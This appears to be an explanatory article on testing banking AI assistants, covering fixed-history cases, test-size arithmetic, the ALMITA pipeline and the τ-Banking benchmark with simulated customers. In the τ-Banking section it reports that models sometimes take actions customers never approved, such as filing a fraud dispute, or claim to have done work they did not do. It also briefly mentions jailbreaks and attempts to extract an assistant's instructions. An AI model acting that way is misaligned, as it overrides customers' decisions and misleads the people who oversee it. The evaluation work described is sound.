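# Building conversational test suites for banking assistants

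## What a test suite for a banking assistant has to do

A banking assistant is software that a bank's customers talk to in ordinary language, usually in the bank's app. Current assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. A plausible reply can still be wrong, so a bank needs to find out how often its assistant makes mistakes before customers do. It does this with a test suite, which is a collection of situations to put to the assistant, each with a known correct result, and rules for scoring the assistant's responses.

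### From answering questions to moving money

Bank of America launched its assistant, Erica, in 2018. ATM Marketplace's *Bank of America's Erica surpasses 3B user interactions* (2025) lists among its services balance trends, eligibility for the bank's rewards programme, advice on nearly 50 investment topics and appointments with a banker. Bank of America (2026) counted 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025. At that volume, one error in every ten thousand interactions would mean about 70,000 errors a year.

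Some newer assistants are designed to analyse a customer's spending or act on the account. Trust Bank, a digital-only lender in Singapore, launched a chatbot in September 2026 that answers questions about card spending, such as spending at one merchant or on a holiday abroad. Chee reported in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (2026) that its larger rival DBS planned to let retail customers ask a chatbot to waive a fee or block a card, from November at the earliest. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Lloyds, in Britain, designed its assistant to take a customer's message about a payment, plan the steps and carry out the transaction.

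At Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, chat is the main way to bank. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's assistant, which turns a message such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" (10 Malaysian ringgit) into a payment for the customer to approve. The assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month.

A banking assistant's mistake can send a customer's money to a stranger, and the bank may not get it back, whereas most customer service mistakes can be settled with an apology or a refund. Ryt Bank tolerates hallucinations, or details the model has made up, in at most 0.5% of cases where money moves and 2% of harmless cases, such as questions about products. Even the stricter limit would allow 400 faulty cases in 80,000 transactions, so the bank puts further checks between the assistant and the money.

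Banks have also not settled who pays when software moves money wrongly. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week that other companies' AI agents may not move their customers' money. Bank of America is writing liability rules with the developers of such agents. A bank that runs its own assistant presumably bears any such loss alone, so it has a strong reason to test the assistant first.

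### One transfer, message by message

A sample conversation from Chua and colleagues shows the parts of a test. A customer asks to send money to Jane for lunch. The assistant asks for Jane's account details, the customer gives a bank and an account number, the assistant asks how much, and the customer answers "RM500". Each message is a turn, so this conversation has five turns, three from the customer and two from the assistant.

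Every customer message first goes through a guardrail, a filter on what goes into the assistant or comes out of it. Ryt Bank's guardrail is a language model that sorts messages into permitted ones and several kinds of violation. For example, it blocks a request to reveal the assistant's instructions and lets "RM500" through. For a transfer, the assistant then fills in five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number, the amount and a reference. It submits the transfer request by calling a tool, which is a software function available to the assistant. The bank's payment system checks the balance, the transfer limits and the rules against money laundering, and no money moves until the customer approves a summary of the transfer.

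To turn this conversation into a test case, the testers stop it just before the assistant's next reply. The case consists of the five turns so far and a reference answer, which is the correct result: Jane, Bank ABC, account 7712345678, 500.00, "Lunch". The last message makes no sense on its own, so the assistant has to take the name, bank and account number from earlier turns and the purpose from the first. An error in the purpose is the easiest to miss, because Ryt Bank instructs its assistant to write "Funds Transfer" when the customer has given no purpose. An assistant that had lost track of the first turn would still produce a valid payment to the right person, but with the wrong label.

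Scoring the case requires an outcome check, which tests whether the conversation ended in the right result. A short program can compare the assistant's five fields with the five in the reference answer. If the assistant can call tools during the test, the program can compare the final state of the accounts instead. These checks are easy to run and give the same result every time, but they cover only what the reference answer contains. Malaysian rules require two-factor authentication, such as a fingerprint or a password on top of the usual confirmation, when a transfer to another person takes the day's total above RM250. The transfer for Jane's lunch is well over that amount, but the reference answer has no field for two-factor authentication.

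Comparing fields does not work for free text. When a customer asks how many favourite payees the app can save, the correct number can appear in many different sentences. Testers often use a model judge instead, which is a language model that grades a conversation against written criteria. Judges have biases, possibly including a preference for text from their own model family. For that reason, *DiRAFT* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026), a study at the investment firm Vanguard, used a model that had written none of the conversations for most of its automated grading.

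### Why banks seldom test on real chats alone

A bank with a call centre already has many real conversations it could replay as tests. The most obvious obstacle is confidentiality. Zhang and colleagues worked with 1,357 calls from investors, with names and other identifiers masked. Masking still leaves details of what a customer holds, plans to sell and has to pay.

Rewriting the calls does not reliably remove such facts. The Vanguard team had two language models write new calls using seven methods, and human reviewers checked 100 new calls for each method and model against the originals. One method gave the model an outline of the topics in a single real call, with none of the wording. Of the resulting calls, 20% from one model and 23% from the other repeated a specific private fact about an investor. When the team sampled outlines from topic patterns pooled across many calls, the rate fell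 to 2%. When outlines from pooled patterns always moved to the most common next topic, the rate was 16 to 17%.

A prompt that described only a scenario gave 1%, and some matches may be coincidence, since it drew on no customer's call. Its conversations were also less convincing. In side-by-side comparisons, with ties split evenly, annotators preferred the calls from sampled, pooled patterns 75% of the time. These calls were about investments, but the same trade-off probably holds for chats about lost cards. A writer who sees less of the real conversations produces test conversations that are safer but less lifelike.

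*The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026), a systematic review that drew on 75 publications, found that methods for making privacy-preserving test data commonly need direct access to real data. One compromise is to invent every record but keep the connections between records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this in a benchmark, a shared test suite for comparing AI systems, with five fictional companies, including Velocity Digital Bank. When scoring, the evaluator can use these connections to tell a correct action from a similar one on the wrong record, such as blocking a customer's other card instead of the stolen one.

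Old chats also lack labels. A transcript records what a member of staff did, which may have been wrong, so somebody would have to work out the correct result for each chat. Google tried something similar when it built a dataset of conversations with virtual assistants. It first had pairs of people talk, one playing the assistant, and then paid crowd workers to label the dialogues. The labels were inconsistent, and the team abandoned the method, as Rastogi and Khaitan recount in *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* (2019).

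The alternative is to start with the correct answer and generate the conversation from it. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) gives a language model a filled-in record and has it write a conversation that should lead to that record. The paper covers German medical consultations, but the method would work as well with a transfer form. However, a model given only a record and a request for a realistic conversation tends to write small variations of the same one, so a thousand of them test an assistant little better than one would.

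Finally, a new product has no chats. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) notes that commercial systems typically start with only a few examples when they expand into a new field. Lloyds dealt with this gap by having thousands of its staff try the assistant before customers could. That yields real conversations, but bank staff know the bank's products and vocabulary better than most customers do.

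### Earlier datasets

Researchers had built public collections of customer-service dialogue before banks put language models in their apps. In 2020, Casanueva and colleagues released BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer questions, each labelled with one of 77 customer intents. The labels distinguish between similar problems, such as a top-up that never went through and one that went through and then vanished. The best classifier of 2020 labelled 93.7% of the questions correctly after training on the full set. But BANKING77 contains no earlier turns, actions or policies, so a system could score perfectly on it and still be unable to handle a message like "RM500".

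Schema-Guided Dialogue, the dataset Google built after giving up on hand labelling, had more than 18,000 conversations in 17 fields, including banking, when it was released in 2019. Two programs playing customer and assistant exchanged abstract moves such as "request amount" or "confirm". Templates turned the moves into rough sentences, which crowd workers rewrote as natural speech. The programs supplied the labels, so nobody had to add them afterwards.

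The simulated bank has few rules. Hugging Face's data card, *Schema-Guided Dialogue*, notes that the simulator itself has no constraints specific to any field, which are all in the scenario and the description of each service. The banking excerpts Hugging Face displays are nearly all balance checks and simple transfers. In these excerpts, the assistant never refuses a transfer or asks customers to prove who they are.

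*Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, or ABCD (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), focuses mainly on company policy. It contains 10,042 conversations, covering 55 kinds of problem, between people playing customers and people playing service staff who had to follow an online shop's written guidelines. Candidates for the staff role took a 20-question quiz on the task, and only a fifth passed. The customers knew their problem but not the procedure, so the two sides had to work it out together. Each kind of problem has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, staff must verify a customer's identity before resetting a password. On the task that spans a whole conversation, the best model at the time scored 31.9%, compared with 82.7% for people.

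These two dialogue collections differ from what a bank needs in their rules rather than their length. Chen and colleagues count about 22 turns per conversation in ABCD and 20 in Schema-Guided Dialogue, several times as many as in the exchange about Jane's lunch. But ABCD's guidelines are for a shop, which can bend its returns policy for a good customer at the cost of a refund. A bank cannot bend the RM250 threshold, because it is a matter of regulation, and none of the three datasets tests a bank's legal duties.

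### Four ways to build a suite

Bank test suites from 2025 and 2026 take four approaches.

- A language model drafts the cases with a fixed history, meaning earlier turns written in advance, and the bank's experts correct them, as at Ryt Bank.
- A simulated customer, a language model told to play one, talks to the assistant live inside a working model of a bank with its own accounts and tools, as in the τ-Banking benchmark.
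- A bank builds its simulated customers from its own records, so that they bring the problems and habits of real ones.
- People write each case by hand, which suits fraud and other situations where a small detail decides what the right response is.

Approaches to testing banking assistants differ on four questions. Should every assistant be given the same earlier turns, or should what the customer says next depend on the assistant's own replies? Do simulated customers behave enough like real ones for a good score to predict good performance in live service? Which errors in generated cases do expert reviewers catch, and which do they miss? And how can a test establish that an assistant followed the banking rules when the result looks the same whether or not it did?

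## Generated cases with fixed histories, corrected by bank experts

A bank that needs a large test suite quickly can have a language model write each conversation up to the reply being tested, have its own experts correct the conversations, and ask the assistant only for that reply. Every assistant then responds to the same conversation history. If this month's version scores lower than last month's, the cause is either a change in the assistant or the slight randomness of language models, which repeated runs can average out.

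A bank that has to change its assistant in a hurry can run such a suite quickly, because each case takes a single reply and most of the scoring needs no staff. Chua and colleagues report that Ryt Bank changes its guardrail's instructions within hours when somebody reports a new jailbreak, a message that tricks a language model into ignoring its rules. A hasty change could also make the guardrail block ordinary transfers, and with a stored suite the bank can check for that the same day.

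Fixed histories also make expert review easier, because an expert can read everything the assistant will receive before the test runs. The language model does the slow drafting, and the expert only has to correct it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed a team that worked with teaching specialists. The team concluded that relying on experts alone would take too long and cost too much, so it generated synthetic dialogues modelled on data from the experts and had the experts spend their time setting the grading standards.

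Some evidence supports having a model write the drafts. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models can turn documents into test questions and answers at least as good as handmade ones. That evidence applies better to questions about a bank's products than to transfers, where the answer depends on what the customer said earlier in the conversation.

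A test case can have an exact reference answer only if the conversation stops at a point where just one next step is correct. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tests whether a model can carry one change through a structured document that it wrote earlier in the conversation, and includes only scenarios in which the request fully determines the correct edits. Testers of a banking assistant have to choose their stopping points in the same way.

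### The format of a Ryt Bank case

Ryt Bank's suite has 2,000 cases, some with a single customer message and some with a history of up to 10 turns. Each case is a short structured record containing a prompt and a reference answer. The prompt includes the customer's latest message, a language code and the past messages, stored in pairs of one customer message and the assistant's reply. Chua and colleagues do not specify whether "10 turns" means messages or pairs, so the longest histories may have 10 messages or 20.

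One of the two published cases has no history. The customer asks to transfer RM1,000 to John and gives the bank and account number in the same message. The message lacks only a purpose, so the correct value for the reference field is the default, "Funds Transfer".

The other published case is the transfer for Jane's lunch, which ends with the message "RM500". The correct values come from three different messages.

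| Field | Correct value | Where the assistant finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jane | The customer's first message |
| Bank | Bank ABC | The customer's second message |
| Account number | 7712345678 | The customer's second message |
| Amount | 500.00 | The latest message |
| Reference | Lunch | The customer's first message |

The assistant's side of the history matters as much as the customer's. Without the stored question "How much would you like to transfer?", a reply of "RM500" could be a savings target or a price. However, the assistant under test might never have phrased its question that way.

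The testers could also stop the conversation one step earlier, before the customer has named an amount. Ryt Bank instructs its assistant to leave a missing field empty and ask the customer for it, so the reference answer would have four completed fields and an empty amount. A program could still check these fields exactly, and only the wording of the assistant's question would need a more flexible judgement.

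Even the completed fields need a rule for values that nearly match the expected one. "Lunch", "lunch" and "Jane's lunch" would all work for the customer, but a strict comparison accepts only one of them. An account number with one wrong digit, however, should always fail.

Ryt Bank's assistant discards the whole conversation when a session ends, so a test case with a fixed history can include everything the assistant would remember of the customer's words. However, the published format leaves out some of what the bank knows. Customers may name a favourite or recent recipient instead of giving an account number, but neither sample has a place for a list of saved recipients, so a request like "Transfer RM10 to Mike" has no exact answer until the case specifies which Mike.

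### What each component needs from a case

Ryt Bank's assistant has three more components behind the guardrail, each a language model with its own instructions. An intent classifier identifies the type of request. Transfers then go to a payment component, and general questions go to an FAQ component. A wrong final answer may come from any of the four components, so a useful suite has cases and reference answers for each.

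For the guardrail, the reference answer is whether to let the message through and, if not, which rule it breaks. The instructions list eight kinds of violation, including violent crime, requests for other people's private data and political topics. A question about making a bomb is easier to classify than a harmless message that resembles a violation. For example, theft and fraud are on the list, and a customer whose card has been stolen will write about both. A guardrail that blocked this customer's message could still get a perfect score on a suite that contained only obvious attacks.

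The intent classifier chooses among six labels: payment, transaction history, account details, spending insights, general questions and casual chat. It can also flag a message as unclear and ask the customer to explain. Its test messages should look like what customers type. Chua and colleagues give "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as an example of a payment request, and trained the classifier on about 100,000 anonymised examples with typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages. Both published test cases, however, are in clean English. A language model asked for a banking conversation will probably write tidier messages than customers do unless the testers ask for mistakes, and an expert who corrects the drafts has to leave those mistakes in.

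Malaysian customers often combine languages in one sentence, as in "Tolong transfer RM50 to Ali", where "tolong" is Malay for "please". Each sample case has one language code, "EN", and a mixed message has no obvious code. These codes are still useful for reporting scores by language, because a single average over a mostly English suite would hide poor results in other languages. *The Good, the Bad, and the Glitches of the Ryt Bank App* (Abdullah, 2025), a hands-on test before the bank's public launch, found that the assistant understood English and Malay but neither Mandarin nor Tamil.

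The payment component needs cases in which it should not proceed immediately with a transfer. It is instructed to reject a bank that is not on the bank's list, to ask again if the amount is zero or negative, and to ask which transfer should come first if the customer requests two at once. Customers can also send pictures of bills and chats instead of typing the details. Abdullah's typed request to send RM20 worked at once, but the assistant failed to recognise screenshots of personal QR codes for DuitNow, a Malaysian payment service. It also could not pay an electricity bill from a PDF unless the file included bank account details. The published cases contain only text, so adding more like them would not have exposed either fault.

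FAQ cases depend on history too. After asking about favourite payees, a customer may type "How many can I save?" The component first rewrites this as a complete question, then searches the bank's help material and writes an answer from what it finds. Any of these steps can introduce an error. A case that stored the expected complete question along with the correct number would help testers tell which step failed. The suite also needs questions that the help material does not cover, where the assistant should say so and direct the customer to the app or the help centre.

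### Five metrics and two limits

Chua and colleagues used the suite to compare five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and ILMU, the bank's in-house model. They scored each on five metrics.

- Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system identifies the customer's intent and gives a relevant, correct response.
- Speed is the inverse of the average response time.
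- Cost effectiveness comes from the estimated computing cost per interaction.
- Risk tolerance covers safety and compliance with local rules. The bank's risk and compliance experts rated it.
- Language proficiency covers fluency, coherence and the handling of several languages. Human raters scored it, but Chua and colleagues do not specify who they were.

Only accuracy directly uses the reference answers, and the paper does not specify who or what judged the free-text replies. The cost figures also mix public prices for the outside models with the bank's internal estimate for its own.

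Chua and colleagues normalised all five scores to a scale from 0 to 1. This helps in choosing among models, but a normalised score does not show whether an assistant stays within the bank's hallucination limits of 0.5% where money moves and 2% in FAQ answers. The ranking is also out of date because the outside models have since had several successors, but the suite can be run again on any newer model.

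The paper's only hallucination rate comes from logs of the live service, where the bank found hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in FAQ answers. The rate among FAQ answers may still exceed the 2% limit for FAQs. If the 1.5% is a share of all conversations, and only half of them were FAQ questions, the FAQ rate could be nearly 3%. Chua and colleagues do not report how the bank searched the logs, and a wrong answer stated confidently would be easy to miss if no customer disputed it.

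### How many cases it takes to test a limit

The bank's limits determine how large a suite has to be. Suppose an assistant makes an error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it answers *n* independent cases without any error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, the testers need enough cases that an assistant exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

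(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

*n* is 598 for the 0.5% limit and 149 for the 2% limit. So the bank needs about 600 transfer cases and 150 FAQ cases, and the assistant has to get all of them right.

Even a good assistant is unlikely to get a perfect score. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.25%, half the stricter limit, would get through 598 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The testers can allow one error if they raise the number of cases to about 950. The larger suite makes a good assistant less likely to fail by chance and still protects customers from bad ones.

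Ryt Bank's 2,000 cases cover four components, and Chua and colleagues do not report how many cases test each one. The full set would be plenty for testing transfers alone, but an even split would give payments only 500 cases. A perfect score on those would put the error rate below 0.6%, and the bank needs a slightly lower limit.

The bank may also want a stricter error limit as it grows. SoyaCincau's *Ryt Bank is now Malaysia's largest digital bank* (2026) reported that it had over 1.5 million customers in August 2026, whereas Chua and colleagues reported 50,000 users of the assistant. If transactions through the assistant grew in proportion, there would be about 2.4 million a month, and 12,000 of them would be faulty at an error rate of 0.5%. Testing a limit of 0.05% would take about 6,000 cases without an error.

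Templates make it easy to reach such numbers. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) starts from a written conversation with placeholders, which a program fills with values from a database. A language model paraphrases the template, people check that the paraphrases keep its meaning, and a program checks that they keep its placeholders. A bank could turn the conversation about Jane into a template and produce hundreds of transfers with different names, banks and amounts, each with a matching reference answer. The experts would only need to approve the template and its paraphrases.

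However, the formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble what customers send. Six hundred versions of the Jane's lunch case mostly test one skill, so an assistant that handles one will probably handle nearly all of them, but it may still fail when a customer corrects an account number halfway through. The number of distinct situations matters more than the number of records, and a perfect score is evidence about live service only to the extent that the suite resembles live messages.

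### What the experts' approval covers

At Ryt Bank, domain experts reviewed and refined the drafts for contextual validity, factual correctness and regulatory compliance. Contextual validity presumably means that the earlier turns make sense together and lead naturally to the last message. The paper does not report how many experts took part, how often they agreed, which model wrote the drafts, or how the cases were split between single-turn and multi-turn. It also does not report how many drafts the experts changed or rejected, so they may have rewritten half the suite or approved nearly all of it unchanged.

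Regulatory compliance is especially hard to interpret because the published reference answers have no entry for two-factor authentication. Malaysia's RM250 threshold for requiring it applies to the day's total when a customer pays another person, but only to the single payment when paying a merchant. A customer who has already sent friends RM200 today therefore needs the second factor to send another RM100, but not to pay an RM100 restaurant bill.

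To test this rule, a case would need that entry, the day's total so far and the type of recipient. The transfers to John and Jane are both above the threshold, so an assistant could match both reference answers perfectly in an app that never asked for a second factor.

The omission may be reasonable, since Ryt Bank probably leaves authentication to conventional software, which it can test separately and more thoroughly than a language model. But if so, accuracy on the suite measures whether the assistant understood the customer, and the experts' check for compliance covers less than the phrase suggests.

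Authentication also does little to correct a misunderstanding. Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, issued revised rules on technology risk on 28 November 2025 (Rahmat Lim, *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology*, 2026). *MFA Update to Malaysian Central Bank Risk Management* (Alex, 2026), written for a company that sells login software, quotes a requirement that each authentication code be specific to the recipient and the amount. This stops a fraudster from reusing a code for another payment, but if the assistant has entered the wrong account number, the customer will produce a valid code for the wrong account.

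The summary shown before approval is the customer's last chance to notice a wrong payment purpose. In an example from *The magic of effortless banking*, on Ryt Bank's website, the summary for a RM50 payment gives the recipient, the amount and a partly hidden phone number, but not the purpose. A customer could not spot the error there, so the test suite is the better place to catch it.

An answer that experts have approved can also become wrong when a bank changes its rules. A notice from HSBC Malaysia (2021) required no authentication for certain transfers of RM250 or less. Since 17 May 2026, HSBC Malaysia has required a fingerprint or other biometric, or a six-digit PIN, for every transfer in its app. A reference answer that correctly allowed a small transfer without authentication in 2021 would now be wrong. A bank that stores reference answers for years needs to record which rule each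 one depends on, so that its experts can find the affected cases when a rule changes.

### From a written procedure to test cases

*Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024) shows in more detail how test cases for general customer service are generated and how many pass review. The researchers built a dataset called ALMITA at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. They started from the written step-by-step procedures that service staff follow and used OpenAI's GPT-4 for all the writing.

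1. GPT-4 writes a procedure for a customer's problem, such as an order that never arrived, and lists the tools the assistant will need.
2. It turns the procedure into a flow graph, a diagram whose boxes are the assistant's actions and whose arrows are the customer's replies or the results of tool calls.
3. It rearranges the flow graph into a conversation graph, in which the customer's messages have boxes of their own.
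4. The pipeline adds some disorder. At each of the assistant's messages there is a chance, for example 20%, that the customer will go off topic or try to manipulate the assistant.
5. A program selects paths through the graph from start to finish.
6. GPT-4 writes one conversation for each path.
7. A program cuts the conversation after every customer message and every tool result. What comes before the cut becomes the fixed history, and the assistant's next message or tool call becomes the reference answer.

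The graph limits what GPT-4 can invent. A model that writes a whole conversation from a page of instructions may invent a refund policy or forget a condition, but when it writes from a path through the graph, the sequence of steps is already set and it only has to word them. GPT-4 also has instructions to put every detail of the procedure into the graph and add nothing else. A program then discards graphs that break formal rules, for example by having more than one starting point. The program can check only the shape of a graph, so people still have to compare the content with the procedure.

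The graph also improves coverage. A language model without one would tend to write the common case over and over, but with a graph the program can count visits to each box and favor those visited less. Each box starts with a weight of one and gains one with every visit, and the chance of choosing a box is inversely proportional to its weight. If three conversations have gone through "order found" and none through "order not found", the weights are 4 and 1, and the next conversation has an 80% chance of going through "order not found".

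Banks already have written procedures, and the method can use these instead of procedures written by GPT-4. If a bank's transfer procedure included a step for amounts above RM250, the graph would branch there, and the program would produce conversations that follow each branch. The request for authentication could be a tool call, which would make it a reference answer and fill the gap in Ryt Bank's published cases.

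Two annotators checked ALMITA's material independently, discussed their differences and removed anything that either still considered incorrect. They kept 192 of 217 conversations (88%), which produced 1,420 tests. Automatic and manual filtering had removed far more before any conversations were generated. GPT-4 wrote 168 procedures for 84 kinds of problem, but the finished dataset covers only 18 procedures and 14 kinds. So most of the review work was checking whether the procedures and graphs made sense, and a bank that started from its own procedures could avoid some of it.

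To test whether the graphs helped, Arcadinho and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 conversations directly from the procedures. The annotators accepted 34 of these, or 68%, compared with 88% when graphs were used. That difference overstates the benefit of the graphs, because the annotators had already removed the bad ones. Arcadinho and colleagues lower the 88% to 78% to account for the flow graphs removed by hand. Their text also mentions seven conversation graphs that were removed, although their table shows none. If the text is right, the same correction lowers the figure to about 62%, which is no better than the result without graphs.

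The stronger argument for graphs is that they save reviewers' time. The annotators checked only 50 conversations written without graphs because these were much harder and slower to check. A flow graph in ALMITA has about 15 boxes on average. An expert who corrects one wrong box corrects every conversation that passes through it, instead of having to find the same mistake in each finished conversation.

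ALMITA's results also show that reference answers are less reliable for scoring messages than for scoring tool calls. GPT-4o, the best model on single tests, passed 88.9% of them but passed every test in only 14.1% of the conversations. Some of those failures may have been acceptable replies. Tool calls have exact answers, but for messages the scoring program measured how similar the assistant's text was to GPT-4's reference reply and failed anything below a threshold. Arcadinho and colleagues concede that some of their metrics may be too strict, since a procedure often allows more than one good reply. They also note that models from GPT-4's family may have had an advantage.

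Researchers still cut conversations into tests this way. *Talk to Act* (2026), a benchmark for robots that take spoken or written instructions, stops each conversation before the next tool call and supplies the correct earlier responses as history. It uses a language model to find and repair errors in the drafts, whereas Ryt Bank used experts.

Expert correction matters less for ranking assistants than for checking whether one meets a strict error limit. Arcadinho and colleagues ran their pipeline again without human filtering and obtained 2,696 tests. These ranked the assistants in the same order as the curated set, with a correlation of 0.98 between the scores. A wrong reference answer tends to make every assistant fail that test, so it has little effect on the ranking. But if the error limit is 0.5%, ten wrong reference answers in a suite of 2,000 would be enough to put a flawless assistant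 at the limit.

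## Simulated customers in a working model of a bank

If an assistant can close accounts and file disputes, the most important thing for a bank to check is the state of the accounts after a conversation. Testers can check this directly by building a small working model of a bank, with its own customers, accounts, policies and tools, and having the assistant talk to a simulated customer there. When the conversation ends, a program compares the model bank's database with the one a correct conversation would have produced.

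This means testers don't have to predict what a good assistant would say. Unlike ALMITA's similarity scores, a database comparison allows any wording, as long as the right card goes to the right address.

The comparison is also stricter than a list of expected fields, because it covers records that the assistant should have left alone. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a post by a company that builds customer-service assistants, reports that many models carry out the expected actions and then add others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside an order for a replacement card. The extra dispute makes the final database wrong, so the assistant fails. An assistant also gets no credit for just saying it has done something. Kundu's *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (2026) describes a test system built by Microsoft that also grades assistants on the records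 they leave behind, and checks whether they can succeed twenty times in a row.

The live conversation matters as much as the database. With real customers, an assistant learns only what its own questions bring out, whereas a fixed history contains questions somebody else wrote, usually good ones. If the assistant never asks which cards were in a lost wallet, it may leave one of them active. A test whose history already includes that question and its answer would not reveal the mistake.

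### From τ-bench to τ-Banking

Sierra released τ-bench (tau stands for "tool-agent-user") in June 2024. Its test cases, called tasks, were live conversations with simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. Early assistants, including some built on GPT-4, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks. They succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task about 25% of the time.

The next version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), let the customer act as well. It added a phone company whose assistant can enable roaming on a line, but only the customer can turn off the phone's airplane mode, so the assistant has to explain what to do. Each task combines small faults drawn from 15 groups, and each fault has functions that create it, fix it and check that the phone works again. A program combined the faults into 2,285 tasks, of which the researchers used 114. It also confirmed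 that each task stayed unsolved until the last fix, so an assistant could not pass by making only some of the fixes.

In March 2026, researchers from Sierra and Princeton University added τ-Banking, a test suite set in an invented bank called Rho-Bank (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*). The assistant starts with a short general policy and has to look up everything else in 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

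The assistant always has 14 tools. The documents mention another 51, which it can use only after finding their names and unlocking them. The tool for freezing a debit card is called "freeze_debit_card_3892", a name that a model is unlikely to guess. An assistant that has not found the right procedure therefore usually cannot carry it out, and the failure shows in the database.

### How the researchers built the bank

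Rho-Bank began as a table, which language models built by listing product categories, such as credit cards and savings accounts, then the products and procedures in each category, and then the values that describe each product, such as an annual fee or a cash-back rate. The team used four models from three companies throughout so that wording and structure would vary.

In the second stage, the models turned the table into documents. For each product, they generated titles that a bank's help pages might have, such as "How do I view my monthly cashback?" They divided the product's values among those titles and wrote an article covering each group. An assistant comparing two accounts may therefore have to open several documents for each. The articles could contain placeholders for values such as the interest rate on the Green Account, and the real values went in at the end.

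People then wrote the tasks and the customer database with help from language models. They built each task around a common piece of bank work, such as replacing a card or disputing a payment, and added whatever documents and tools it needed. The credit card referral tasks, for instance, required new documents on who may refer a friend and what the reward is. For each task, they also listed the smallest set of documents an assistant would need.

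The fourth stage ran alongside the third. When a new task needed a different fee or an extra rule, the team changed the table and regenerated only the affected documents, with some editing by hand.

Finally, two reviewers who had not written the tasks audited each one independently. They checked that the expected final database was correct, that the list of documents was complete and contained nothing unnecessary, and that an assistant could finish the task with those documents and the documented tools. They also worked through at least one correct solution per task by hand. After the main experiments, the team checked all the recorded conversations for shortcuts that let an assistant pass without the intended reasoning. Shi and colleagues do not report whether the reviewers had ever worked in a bank, or how many tasks they sent back.

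The table proves its worth when somebody writes a task with one correct answer. In the paper's example, a customer wants a savings account with interest below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fees, and only the Sky Blue account meets all three conditions. A program can confirm this by filtering the table, and it can repeat the check whenever the table changes. Suppose somebody later adds a second account that also qualifies. The check fails at once, and the team can correct the task before it marks a good recommendation as wrong. Without the table, a person would have to look for the conflict in 698 documents, and the three values might be in three different ones. (In one of the published tasks, Sky Blue is a business checking account, so the example may be only an illustration.)

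That published task is much harder than the example. The owner of a small design studio wants one business checking account and one business savings account, and reveals seven requirements during the conversation. These requirements leave three of the eight checking accounts and three of the seven savings accounts. The assistant then has to use the bank's promotion notices, some of which expired two days before the simulated date, to choose one account of each type.

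### What the simulated customer is told to do

The simulated customer has a page of instructions describing a character and a goal, the details the character can give to prove their identity, and rules for the decisive moments. Each rule ties the customer's next message or action to something the assistant has done. For example, if the assistant asks about shipping, the customer requests express delivery. Under another rule, once the assistant has frozen all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model improvises whatever the rules don't cover.

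These rules let the writers test a change of plan that depends on what the assistant does. They also stop the customer from giving away the solution. Shi and colleagues note that many simulated customers accidentally reveal later parts of the conversation to the assistant.

One published task depends entirely on restricting what the simulated customer may ask for. The customer asks to close a Platinum Rewards card because the annual fee is too high. Rho-Bank's policy is to waive the fee for a year if a customer of at least two years complains about it, and this customer will keep the card if the assistant offers the waiver. The instructions forbid the simulated customer to ask for the waiver, since the character does not know it exists.

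Before making the offer, the assistant has to check for open disputes and pending replacement cards, find an unpaid balance of $75 and settle it from the customer's checking account. It then has to check whether the bank has made similar offers in the past year, ask why the customer wants to leave and record the reason. An assistant that closes the card as requested could fail even if the conversation is short and friendly.

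In another task, the rules make the simulated customer argue. A consultant wants to close two accounts and open two others, in an order that would not work. A customer with any closed account on record cannot open a new business account. Opening a savings account requires an existing account at least 14 days old, and closing the consultant's older checking account would leave one that is 12 days old. When the assistant proposes a different order, the customer objects that it makes sense to clean up first, and agrees only after an explanation.

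A language model playing the customer can also break its instructions. To measure how often this happens, Shi and colleagues had two annotators with customer service experience label every customer message in 194 conversations (two conversations per task). Four conversations (2%) contained an error that could make even a perfect assistant fail, such as invented identity details. Barres and colleagues had found critical errors in 12% of conversations with the online shop from τ-bench and 6% of those with their phone company, where the customer's tools limited what the model could do.

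The simulated customer's 2% error rate hardly matters when the best assistants fail three tasks in four. But the simulated customer could cause four times as many failures as an assistant that just met Ryt Bank's 0.5% limit, so somebody would have to read each failed conversation to find out which of the two was at fault. The error rate also covers only whether the simulated customer follows its script, and real customers may behave quite differently.

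### A lost wallet

Shi and colleagues publish an abbreviated record of one conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 plays both the assistant and the customer. The customer may have lost a wallet with two debit cards, one for a Bluest Account and one for a Light Green Account. The assistant searches the documents and suggests freezing both cards. The customer agrees and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number.

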